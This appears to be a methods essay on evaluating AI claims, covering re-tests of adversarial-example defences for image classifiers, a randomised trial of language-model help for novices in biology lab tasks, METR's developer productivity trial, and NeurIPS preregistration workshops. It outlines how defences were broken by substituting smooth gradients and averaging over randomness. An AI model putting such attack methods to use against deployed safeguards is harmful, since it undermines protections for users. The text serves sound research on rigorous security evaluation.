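In an invented example, a company protects its classifier with a filter that rounds pixel values to a few levels, hoping to erase an attacker's small changes. Its researchers test the filter against two attackers. Both know the classifier, but only one knows about the filter.

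| Largest change to a pixel value | Accuracy, attacker unaware of the filter | Accuracy, attacker who knows the filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% |
| 2/255 | 90% | 71% |
| 8/255 | 81% | 9% |
| 16/255 | 58% | 0% |

At the usual bound, the company could truthfully advertise 81% accuracy under attack, while a competitor could truthfully report 9%. Even against the informed attacker, the filter appears to perform reasonably well if the plan allows only 2 steps. Researchers who fix the bound and the attacker's knowledge beforehand cannot choose the most favorable result in the table.

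Measured robustness depends strongly on the perturbation bound. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), networks of the same design had 47% robust accuracy at a bound of 8/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models.

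### Nine defences from one conference

By 2018, developers routinely tested their defences with gradient searches, and several reported high robust accuracy. That year, ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted nine defence papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues re-tested all nine defences, each on the dataset and under the threat model for which its paper had claimed robustness.

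Seven of the nine defences depended on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. Harmful changes to the image still existed, but the search for them had no usable gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. Other defences changed the image at random, so that the gradient pointed in a different direction each time, or passed the image through so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

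The attack overcame thermometer encoding by running the real defence forwards but replacing it with a smooth function when calculating the gradient. It averaged the gradient over many random draws to overcome random defences.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy under attack, developers' test | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
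| PixelDefend, which "purifies" the image | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Best of several image transformations | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

CIFAR-10 has small photographs in ten classes, while ImageNet has larger photographs in many more classes, so figures can be compared only within a row. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely. Their attack on the seventh, Defense-GAN, succeeded 45% of the time.

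The two remaining defences performed as well as their developers claimed. The better known is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples throughout training and teach the classifier to label them correctly. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so adding thermometer encoding had made the classifier weaker. This happened because the developers had trained the combination against an attack that barely worked.

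The developers' own results had suggested that the white-box attack was too weak. It left their best version at 80% accuracy, while adversarial examples made for a different model cut accuracy to 67%. An attacker with full knowledge can do everything a less informed one can, so the white-box attack should have reduced accuracy at least as much. The developers of random resizing had considered a stronger attack, over more of the random choices, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and reduced accuracy to zero.

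### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it targets. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no developers tested against such attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether this wider testing had solved the problem.

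"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences, chosen to illustrate different ideas, and reported results for all of them. All thirteen had lower accuracy under attack than their developers had claimed, and most were no better than a baseline model. The sample was not random, so the result does not mean that every defence of the period was worthless. But all thirteen had passed peer review, and almost all had passed an adaptive test designed by their own developers.

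Many developers had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence. Others used an attack that maximized a quantity that poorly predicted whether the model would give a wrong label, so even a perfect search could miss input changes that caused one. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the developers' own and needed only published techniques, so Tramèr and colleagues called the problem "methodological rather than technical".

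Carlini worked on both re-evaluations, so they are not fully independent of each other, but outsiders can check them because both teams published their code. Tramèr and colleagues also sent their results to the developers of all thirteen defences. Twelve of the development teams accepted that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

### Why a fixed attack overstates robustness

A developer who tests a defence against one attack fixed in advance measures only how well it resists that attack. Other attacks the threat model permits might succeed where this one fails, so the score can overstate the defence's robustness. The overstatement grows if the developer keeps adjusting the defence until the chosen attack fails, since this amounts to training on the test set. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack, made after the defence is complete, to scoring a model on held-out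 data.

Developers also have little reason to keep looking for attacks that work, because a failed attack makes their defence look robust, even when the attack failed because of a bug in its code. Carlini and colleagues advise developers to change their mindset completely once the defence is finished and try as hard as they can to break it.

A team that runs several attacks can still understate the danger if it reports only the most successful one. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 40 of 100 images and another fools it on 40 different images. Either attack alone gives 60% accuracy, but an attacker can try both on every image, so robust accuracy is at most 20%.

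The plan needs to fix the threat model and the metric but leave the method of attack open. An adaptive attack depends on the defence and on which earlier attempts failed, so nobody can write out its steps beforehand. Leaving the method open is much less dangerous than leaving an analysis open, which lets researchers search for a significant p-value. If an attacker tries fifty methods and the last one produces an image within the bound that the classifier mislabels, the weakness is real, and anyone can check it by running the classifier.

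Defences that use randomness are an exception, because an attack on them may succeed by luck. For random resizing, Athalye and colleagues repeated each test ten times and counted the attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong every time. The classifier's accuracy still fell to zero.

### Checks to write into the plan

Carlini and colleagues turned this experience into a checklist. It begins with a precise threat model and adaptive attacks, and includes reporting accuracy on unaltered images, since a defence that ruins ordinary performance may be useless. It also includes releasing the defence's code and trained models. Before such releases were common, attackers spent most of their time rebuilding defences. In the 2018 study, this took five times as long as testing them.

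Several items on the list test whether the attack itself works.

| Expected result | Likely fault if it does not appear |
|---|---|
| Many small steps fool the classifier more often than one large step | The search is getting stuck |
| A larger bound gives more successes | The search is getting stuck |
| With no bound, every attack succeeds | The attack contains an error |
| Attacks that use the gradient do better than attacks that do not | The defence hides the gradient |
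| Doubling the number of steps changes nothing | The search stopped too early, if successes still rise |

These checks take little effort, and the fourth would have exposed the problem with thermometer encoding. But Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mechanically, because they expect that some useless defences would pass every check and note that some of the strongest defences do not.

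If a developer claims robustness to one kind of change, an attack that uses another kind may reveal something important, but it does not refute the claim.

### RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and each one is different, which makes it hard to compare defences. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) tests every defence with the same program, AutoAttack, which *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes as a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Tramèr and colleagues maintain that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, so *RobustBench* accepts only defences that have usable gradients, contain no randomness and run no optimization loop while classifying. These rules exclude the types of defence that most often appear robust to a standard attack when they are not, but good defences of those types cannot get a score.

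In May 2026, the leading classifier for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 labelled 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. An undefended network in the same table labelled 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0.00%. On RobustBench's leaderboard from late 2020, the best robust accuracy was 65.87%, and an adversarially trained network from 2018 had 44.04%. Because the dataset and bound stayed the same, the increase is good evidence of progress. Some of the increase may come from larger networks, as the 2018 network had 34 layers and the May 2026 leader has 94. The 2020 leaderboard also includes two defences from major conferences in 2019 and 2020 with robust accuracies below 0.3%.

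Developers can adapt to a standard attack, deliberately or not, because it is fixed. Croce and colleagues therefore invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks and aim to show the lowest accuracy that anyone has found. This probably explains why Bunzel gives the MeanSparse classifier an AutoAttack accuracy of 75.28%, which would put it in first place, while RobustBench lists it in second at 73.10%.

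How much accuracy a robust classifier loses also depends on what it is compared with. On unaltered images, the leader is about one percentage point less accurate than the undefended network in its table. Bunzel instead compares robust classifiers with the best ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10, which is right 99.5% of the time. The leader makes more than 12 times as many mistakes on unaltered images as that classifier. On average, 98 robust classifiers were 12 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

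### Do real attackers follow these rules?

Gilmer and colleagues accept that a threat model should be precise, but they argue that defence researchers had mostly chosen one that fits hardly any real attacker. They counted well over fifty papers with essentially the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random image and may alter it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could notice, and found no convincing case.

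"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" sorts attackers by what they need to preserve. A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter must keep the match watchable but can crop it or film it from a television screen, since viewers will tolerate the changes. A spammer can write any message that still carries the advertisement. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can show the camera anything.

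The usual motivating example was a self-driving car misreading a subtly altered stop sign, but an attacker could simply knock the sign over. That takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, and the car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway. The pixel bound also isn't a good measure of what people notice, because shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see but can change many pixel values by far more than 8 steps.

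Practitioners seem to have had similar doubts. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey of organizations in which a respondent said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic", and argues that the usual threat model gives practitioners little reason to care.

Carlini and colleagues conceded in 2019 that the pixel bound is highly limited and does not match real threats well. They defend it because everyone can tell whether an attack obeyed it, so researchers can build on one another's results. They add that a classifier that fails under small pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, likewise say that withstanding attacks within the bound is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and that even this limited problem remains largely unsolved.

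A model's failure against a hypothetical attacker shows that a real attacker could defeat it if the real one can do everything the hypothetical one can. A person who uploads a picture to a content filter controls every pixel, so the filter's weakness to bounded pixel changes matters, provided the person knows enough about the filter. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign does not control every pixel the camera records, so a classifier could fail the pixel test and still withstand the stickers.

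A classifier's success against pixel changes within the stated bound is weak evidence that it will withstand other kinds of image damage. Croce and colleagues tested four classifiers on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The undefended classifier was right 74.4% of the time, while the three hardened against pixel changes were right 22.0% to 38.8% of the time. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image damage, but someone who chose a hardened classifier expecting "robust" to include fog would have done worse on these images than with the undefended one.

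The stronger argument for a fixed bound is that it lets researchers build on earlier work. Athalye and colleagues could refute claims from 2018 because the developers had stated a bound. The rise from 44% to almost 74% is meaningful because that bound stayed the same, and researchers still use it in late 2026. No formula can decide whether a spam message still carries its advertisement or a cropped boxing match is still worth watching, so a benchmark with those rules would need human judges and would be harder to repeat. For language-model safeguards, the attacker may be an ordinary person seeking help with something harmful. Rando and colleagues find that developers have again overestimated robustness in this setting and that attacks are even harder to bound.

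The choice of threat model depends on the claim. Researchers who want to compare training methods can use the pixel bound and say so. For a claim about security, Carlini and colleagues ask for a threat model that realistically describes some attacker, and Gilmer and colleagues ask for at least one convincing example of a system under that kind of attack. A team that sells a copyright filter would have to test it on cropped and re-filmed videos, which pirates already use.

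## A randomised trial of AI help for novices in a biology laboratory

Unlike the makers of a copyright filter, researchers who study whether chatbots make biological weapons easier to build have no real attacks to test on. They can't recruit the attackers or let anyone attempt the real task, so they need a substitute for each. Whether chatbots help became a pressing question in early 2025, when language models began to outperform biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to one researcher's lessons from the trial described below (METR, 2026).

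Written tests don't measure hands-on laboratory skills, which biologists mostly learn from one another. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 beginners laboratory tasks and randomly chose which of them could use language models. In a randomised trial like this, any difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance should come from the models.

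### From the threat model to the design

The attacker in this threat model has no laboratory training, wants to build a virus from a known genetic sequence, and has no expert to ask. Hong and colleagues therefore recruited adults around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from a biological field, so they may have known more biology than a typical attacker. They may also have cared less about finishing, because they took part for hourly pay and had no wish to harm anyone.

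Both groups had internet access, but only one could also use language models. An attacker without a chatbot can still search the web, read textbooks and watch videos. If the comparison group had lacked these resources, the measured benefit of language models would have included help that a beginner can already find online. The team blocked email and chat for everyone, and blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, including the AI summaries in search engines. All participants took a four-hour course on using language models before random assignment, so training could not explain a difference between the groups.

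The trial used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran them without safety classifiers, the filters that stop dangerous exchanges. It therefore tested what novices could learn from the models, not how well the companies' safeguards work.

Participants worked on five tasks that stood in for building a dangerous virus but used non-hazardous materials: micropipetting (measuring tiny amounts of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one project. A real attacker would also have to do these things, and would probably succeed less often than the participants did. The trial did not measure how much language models help with the missing steps,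 and the models could plausibly be more useful for planning than for hands-on laboratory work.

The primary endpoint was completion of all three tasks in what the team calls the core sequence, which consists of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. This follows from the threat model, since an attacker who completes only two of the tasks has no virus. The endpoint is also demanding, because a participant who fails any one task does not meet it.

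An independent statistician randomly assigned participants 1:1, with 77 in the language-model group and 76 in the internet-only group. The draw used public random numbers issued at times named in the preregistration, so nobody could repeat it until they got an outcome they liked. Participants worked through 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from.

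### What the two registrations protect

Hong and colleagues preregistered the trial before participants began. They registered the full statistical analysis plan after the trial had started but before unblinding, when the analysts learn who was in which group.

After preregistration, the team made two changes that affect the main result. The preregistered z-test relies on an approximation that fails when there are few successes. Few participants succeeded, so the team switched to Fisher's exact test, which does not need the approximation. After the sessions ended, the team also lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original, because participants had received too little material to reach the old threshold reliably.

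Analysts who do not know which group is which cannot choose a test or threshold to favour one of them. This matters here because only nine people completed the core sequence, and reclassifying two or three of them as not having completed it could have changed which group did better.

The later plan was not independent of the data, because by then the staff could see how many participants were succeeding overall, and they used that knowledge. Easing an endpoint that almost nobody can reach is legitimate, but "completed the core sequence" then means something easier than it did in June. The plan's protection against bias also depends on blinding. Two coordinators who collected samples knew which group each participant was in, though they took no part in scoring or analysis. Neither registration covers analyses that the team thought of afterwards.

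### Four successes against five

Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with internet only (6.6%). The one-sided test, which could detect only a benefit from the models, gave a p-value of 0.759.

| Task | Internet only | With language models | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 0.329 |
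| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | 0.290 |
| **Core sequence (primary endpoint)** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.759** |

The language-model group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly on cell culture, which it completed about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the cell culture result had a p-value of 0.025. This is weaker evidence than it looks because Hong and colleagues tested four tasks as secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, and a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. Excluding people after randomisation can also make the groups unequal, so the main analysis rightly kept all 153 participants and counted those who dropped out as failures.

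In the chat logs, the models gave participants usable step-by-step guidance for cell culture but often recommended the wrong materials for cloning, which may explain why they helped unevenly. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any language model. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to the models came to see them as less useful, while those without access came to see them as more useful.

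Computer-based tests of the same generation of models had suggested a much larger benefit. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of this kind, lists one in which 57 novices, working entirely on computers, were 4.16 times as accurate with language models as without. Most of that gain evidently does not carry over to laboratory work, at least for beginners in their first eight weeks.

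### What size of effect the trial could have found

Hong and colleagues had expected the endpoint to be much easier to reach. They expected 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the language-model group to complete the core sequence, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give 90% power. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted rates of 12% and 27%. The planning figure for cell culture with internet only was 53%, close to the 55.3% observed. But the team had assumed 58.5% for molecular cloning and observed 18.4%, and had assumed 42% for virus production and observed 11.8%.

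With about 76 people per group and a base rate of 6.6%, one can work out how high the rate *p* in the language-model group would have to be for the trial to have 80% power. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the gap between the groups must be about 2.49 standard errors, of which 1.645 come from the significance level and 0.842 from the power:

*p* − 0.066 = 2.49 × √((0.066 × 0.934 + *p*(1 − *p*))/76).

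For the trial to detect an effect reliably, the success rate with AI help would have had to reach about 20%, more than triple the rate without it. Fisher's exact test, which is stricter when successes are rare, raises the required rate to about 22%. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A null result from such a trial does not show that language models have no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI help to 6.9 points better. On a base of 6.6%, an increase of 6.9 points would slightly more than double the share of beginners able to make a virus, which would be a serious matter for biosecurity. The trial would have needed about 280 people per group to have 80% power to detect a doubling.

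The interval does rule out the 15-point increase that the forecasters predicted and the 21.6-point increase that the team had planned for. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the result.

A larger pilot might have revealed the problem, since the success rates for cloning and virus production were less than a third of what the team assumed. It would have had to run for weeks, because participants took that long to reach the later tasks.

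### The pooled estimate of 1.4

Nine successes are too few to support much of a conclusion, so Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks, which together had 279 successes. Their statistical model estimates how difficult each task is, how skilled each participant is, and how much language models help with each task, while pulling the five effects towards a common average. For a "typical" task of this kind, the estimated success rate with language models is 1.42 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that language models help at all is 85.5%.

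The registered plans did not include this analysis, so it is exploratory, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. They tried four versions of the statistical model and got broadly similar pooled estimates, which makes it unlikely that they picked a flattering version. But all four versions use the same 153 people and tasks, so their agreement doesn't show that the result would hold in a new sample.

The 1.42 estimate also has weaknesses. The five observed ratios average about 1.25, so some of the 1.42 comes from the way the statistical model combines them. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, so an advantage in cell culture could show up again in virus production. They also chose which tasks to spend time on. Five tasks selected by one team are weak evidence about typical tasks, and a per-task ratio doesn't measure the effect on building a virus.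 For the core sequence, the same statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

A further analysis divided the tasks into 22 steps, and more of the language-model group completed 21 of them. These 21 comparisons are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones, so the comparisons largely repeat one another. The trial gives moderate evidence that language models helped beginners get started and get further, but only weak evidence for or against the claim that they helped more beginners finish.

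The trial mostly tested models from mid-2025, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. Participants received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out in August, but most of the work was done by then. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, METR had measured a time horizon about five times as long as GPT-5's for a newer model. People may also learn to use the models better. In the trial, 40% of the language-model group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong. But participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so heavier use alone might not have helped. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst case.

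### METR's trial of experienced developers

Experts also overestimated AI's effect in a trial of experienced programmers rather than novices. For the METR study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. Each listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long every task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI tools. Because each developer worked under both conditions, differences in skill between people mostly cancelled out, so the trial needed far fewer people than the one in biology.

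The outcome was the percentage change in the time a task took, including revisions after another developer had reviewed the code. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Economists had predicted that AI would shorten the work by 39%, machine learning researchers by 38% and the developers by 24%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

Becker and colleagues settled several things before each random assignment, most importantly the list of tasks. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or pull requests, and AI can raise both without getting more work done, for instance by writing longer code. AI can't add tasks to a fixed list, though a developer using it may still do more than a task requires. The forecasts were also useful, because nobody who had predicted a 38% time saving could later claim to have expected a slowdown.

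The paper's main text does not mention a preregistration, and the team made choices in the analysis. A simple comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, while the 19% comes from a regression that adjusts for difficulty, because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts. The adjustment is sensible and makes the result less dramatic, which is evidence that the team did not choose it to impress. Other methods gave similar slowdowns. Becker and colleagues also examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects. They call this evidence speculative because the trial was too small for so many comparisons.

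Developers recorded their own times and knew when they were using AI. This is normally a serious weakness, but any wishful reporting should have made AI look faster, so it is unlikely to explain the slowdown. The result applies to experts working on large, familiar projects with the tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues consider it compatible with a large benefit for people starting a new project or working in unfamiliar code.

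In 2026 METR changed the experiment's design. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that METR warned in its February follow-up of selection effects among newly recruited developers and called the result for them "very weak evidence". The original design is vulnerable to this problem because developers volunteer and supply their own tasks. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for only five of them. If the developer holds those five back to avoid having to do them by hand, the trial will find no effect, although AI would have saved a quarter of the total time. Statistical adjustment cannot reliably recover tasks that never entered the data. As more programmers rely on AI, more of them have a reason to hold tasks back or not take part.

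Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running trials of AI's effect on human performance. One suggested using staggered product launches, in which a company gives some customers a new tool before others. People would then not have to give up AI for an experiment. But a launch works as an experiment only if the order is unrelated to who would benefit most, and a company would normally prefer to start with its keenest customers.

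### Both trials against the proposed standards

Clinical trials have long had common rules, but trials of AI are too recent to have them. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, drawn from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. The table applies five of their requirements to the two trials.

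| What Kelly and colleagues ask for | Biology trial | Developer trial |
|---|---|---|
| A public plan before the start | Preregistration before the start, analysis plan before unblinding | None mentioned in the main text |
| One primary outcome | Completion of the core sequence | Change in time per task |
| No change of metric midway | Lower threshold for virus production | None reported |
| Scoring by people who do not know the group | Yes | No, developers timed themselves |
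| A fixed version of the AI | No, new models arrived in August | No, developers chose their own tools |

The biology trial does well against the guidelines by Kelly and colleagues, but its main results use only the new threshold for virus production. Kelly and colleagues want results under both the old and the new definition when a change of metric is unavoidable. They also ask researchers to flag support from AI companies whose products they test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, helped to fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues disclose this and state that funders had no authority over the design.

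Keeping the AI fixed is harder to justify than the other requirements. A model that changes unnoticed can ruin a comparison, and one researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had seen a model start refusing requests while a study was being prepared. But an attacker would switch to a better model as soon as it came out, so letting participants do the same fits the threat model. Researchers then cannot attribute the result to any particular model.

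Another interviewee raised a limitation that no guideline can fix: a trial has to pick one route to harm, and finding no benefit on that route does not rule out a benefit on the others. The biology trial tested beginners who worked alone. METR notes that studies of whether AI helps teams of experts would be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. Two of Paskov's co-authors also worked on the biology trial, so the interviews are not fully independent support for its design.

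Kelly and colleagues' most debatable proposal is to require a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims that AI causes an effect. They argue that false positives could set bad precedents in a young field. Under this rule, the cell culture result, with a p-value of 0.025, would count as suggestive at most, which seems right. But a stricter threshold makes real effects easier to miss. With the original assumptions, the biology trial would have needed about 130 people per group instead of 75. To detect a doubling from 6.6%, it would have needed about 510 per group instead of 280. The trial already cost $1.9 million with 153 participants and occupied four people for more than a year.

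In a trial of a drug or a productivity tool, a false positive is often the worse mistake because people then pay for something that does not work, but in research on misuse, a false negative could leave a danger without safeguards. A plan for a misuse trial should therefore start from the smallest effect that would change a decision, and choose the sample size and significance level to suit. Hong and colleagues sized their trial for the effect they expected, and note that experts disagree about how much help novices would need to get for it to matter. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following their guidelines improves research.

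*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), based on a small pilot, argues that such studies should drop significance tests and describe how AI changes what people do, rather than try to settle whether it helps. The larger trial partly supports this view. Its researchers learned from the logs that the models gave poor guidance on cloning, which the success rates alone could not explain. But without a comparison group, they would not have known that beginners did about as well with the internet alone.

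A future trial could get more information from the same number of people by registering the furthest step each participant reaches as its primary endpoint, because participants who don't finish would also contribute information. This endpoint would match the threat model less closely, since an attacker who gets halfway has no virus. The plan should therefore still include completion of the whole sequence as a secondary outcome.

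## Registered reports at the NeurIPS workshops of 2020 and 2021

The biology trial's researchers preregistered their plan, a step that does not require peer review. At three conference workshops between 2019 and 2021, a small group of machine learning researchers tried a format that does require it. They called it "pre-registration", but Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues point out in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) that most researchers would call it a registered report.

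### Reviewing papers without results

In *Should We Preregister Experiments In Computer Vision?*, Henriques, Albanie and colleagues (2019) argued that reviewers could easily come to favour small gains on popular benchmarks over other scientific merits. Authors then added unrelated improvements to beat the best published score, which made their main idea hard to judge. Ideas that failed stayed unpublished, so other groups wasted time retrying them.

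The first trial was a workshop at ICCV, a leading computer vision conference. Authors submitted plans without experiments by 20 July 2019, then had from 10 August to 26 October to run the experiments. The workshop stayed small, with seven papers listed in VisionBib's *Journals starting with prer* and five on the conference's own page, ICCV's *Should We Pre-Register Experiments in Computer Vision?* (2019).

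In December 2020 the organisers moved to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, for what Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues called a full pilot study (*The pre-registration experiment*, 2020). Authors had to argue from theory or published evidence that their idea was worth testing. Reviewers judged those arguments and the experiment's design, since there were no scores to compare.

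The organisers repeated the workshop in 2021. Its website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, gives the timetable.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2021 | Authors submit a proposal of at most five pages, without results |
| 20 to 27 September | Reviewers assess the proposals |
| 1 to 8 October | Authors reply to the reviews |
| 22 October | Organisers announce their decisions |
| 13 December | Authors present their proposals at the workshop |
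| 7 May 2022 | Final deadline for papers with results |

A results paper consisted of the proposal and a recommended maximum of four pages on the experiments. In the second round, reviewers checked whether the authors had made a "good-faith attempt" to complete the proposed experiments. They therefore could not reject a paper because its idea had failed. The website does not specify how far authors could depart from their plan.

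Authors also did not have to submit their results. A team with a disappointing result could drop the project, and a team with an excellent one could probably publish it somewhere more prestigious. The format therefore stopped reviewers from favoring positive results, but authors could still favor them when deciding what to submit.

### How many proposals became papers

The Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR) published the results from the first NeurIPS workshop in July 2021 as *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2021), a volume of 23 papers. Bertinetto and colleagues had scheduled eight talks by authors, but only seven of those projects have a paper in the volume, so at least one team dropped out.

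The 2021 workshop accepted ten proposals. At least three became results papers, according to *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021), an entry in the computer science bibliography dblp. The workshop's website doesn't give the number of submissions, but the accepted proposals have ID numbers up to 29. If the submission system counted up from 1, teams started at least 29 submissions, and at most about a third were accepted.

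In *The pre-registration workshop*, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues took requests to repeat the 2020 event as a sign of strong interest. But dblp's *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists no proceedings after 2021, so the format seems to have ended then, at least at NeurIPS. Even *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, a 2023 paper by Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, overlooked the workshops' results, stating that the events had "seemingly" produced no publications.

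Gundersen argued in a column for the magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that registered reports fit the field badly. AI researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, which have one deadline and one round of review. If a conference accepted a plan and the researchers then missed the deadline for results, the conference would have to publish an experiment without an outcome. Gundersen thought journals were better suited to registered reports but found that none of the top 20 AI journals accepted them. Eighteen of those journals did encourage authors to share code and data.

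The workshops solved the deadline problem by publishing results separately, months after the event. MSR's *Registered Reports* (2020) announces a pilot track for the same format at a software engineering conference. Two rounds of review are therefore feasible at a conference. Motivating authors to complete both was probably harder, because a workshop paper usually counts for less in a researcher's career than a main conference paper.

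### A failed prediction about the cerebellum

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Simulated Cerebellum*, a paper from the 2020 workshop, Yuezhang, Li and Chen wanted to know whether adversarial examples can fool biological neural circuits as well as artificial ones. They simulated the cerebellum, a part of the brain that neuroscientists often model as a learning system.

Their proposal predicted that three features of the cerebellum would make the simulation more robust: the network's width, sparse connections in one layer, and a process that weakens certain connections during learning. None of them produced a significant improvement. The abstract in the PMLR volume still says the paper "will investigate" the question, then reports the negative result, so readers can compare the prediction with the outcome. The abstract mentions no change to the planned experiments.

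Yuezhang and colleagues concluded that the real cerebellum is probably vulnerable too, and encouraged neuroscientists to try to fool it. This conclusion goes well beyond the experiment, because three features that failed to help in a simulation are weak evidence about a living brain, which has many others. Peer review of the plan had fixed the hypotheses before the experiment, but it could not prevent the researchers from drawing a broad conclusion from the results.

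At least four of the 23 abstracts report that the main idea did not work. Another paper's failure is hard to interpret. Palm, Najarro and Risi predicted that a neural network would cope better with new environments if its connections had to share a small number of learning rules. Their networks performed poorly, apparently because learning the rules and assigning them to connections at the same time was difficult. Meanwhile, other researchers reduced the number of rules by grouping similar ones. The prediction therefore remains open, although the result counts against one way of building such a network.

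The volume also includes successes, such as a video generator whose developers reported a record score at its image size. There is no comparison group of similar projects under ordinary review, so nobody can tell from these papers how much difference the format made.

### Why a held-out test set seemed to be enough

Machine learning already had protection against chance findings. Researchers fit several candidate models to training data, compare them on separate validation data, and score the best one on a held-out test set. A model that has memorized noise in the training data will do badly on the test set. Datasets are also much larger than in psychology, and researchers rarely rely on significance tests. Hofman and colleagues explain that the field could therefore seem immune to the problems that led psychologists to preregister.

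This protection depends on using the test set only once. Suppose researchers score 20 versions of a model on the same 1,000 test questions, and every version has a true accuracy of 80%. Each score has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2/1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points.

No version is better than the others, but if the errors are independent, the highest of 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The researchers would report roughly 82.4% for the top-scoring version, which would score about 80% on new questions.

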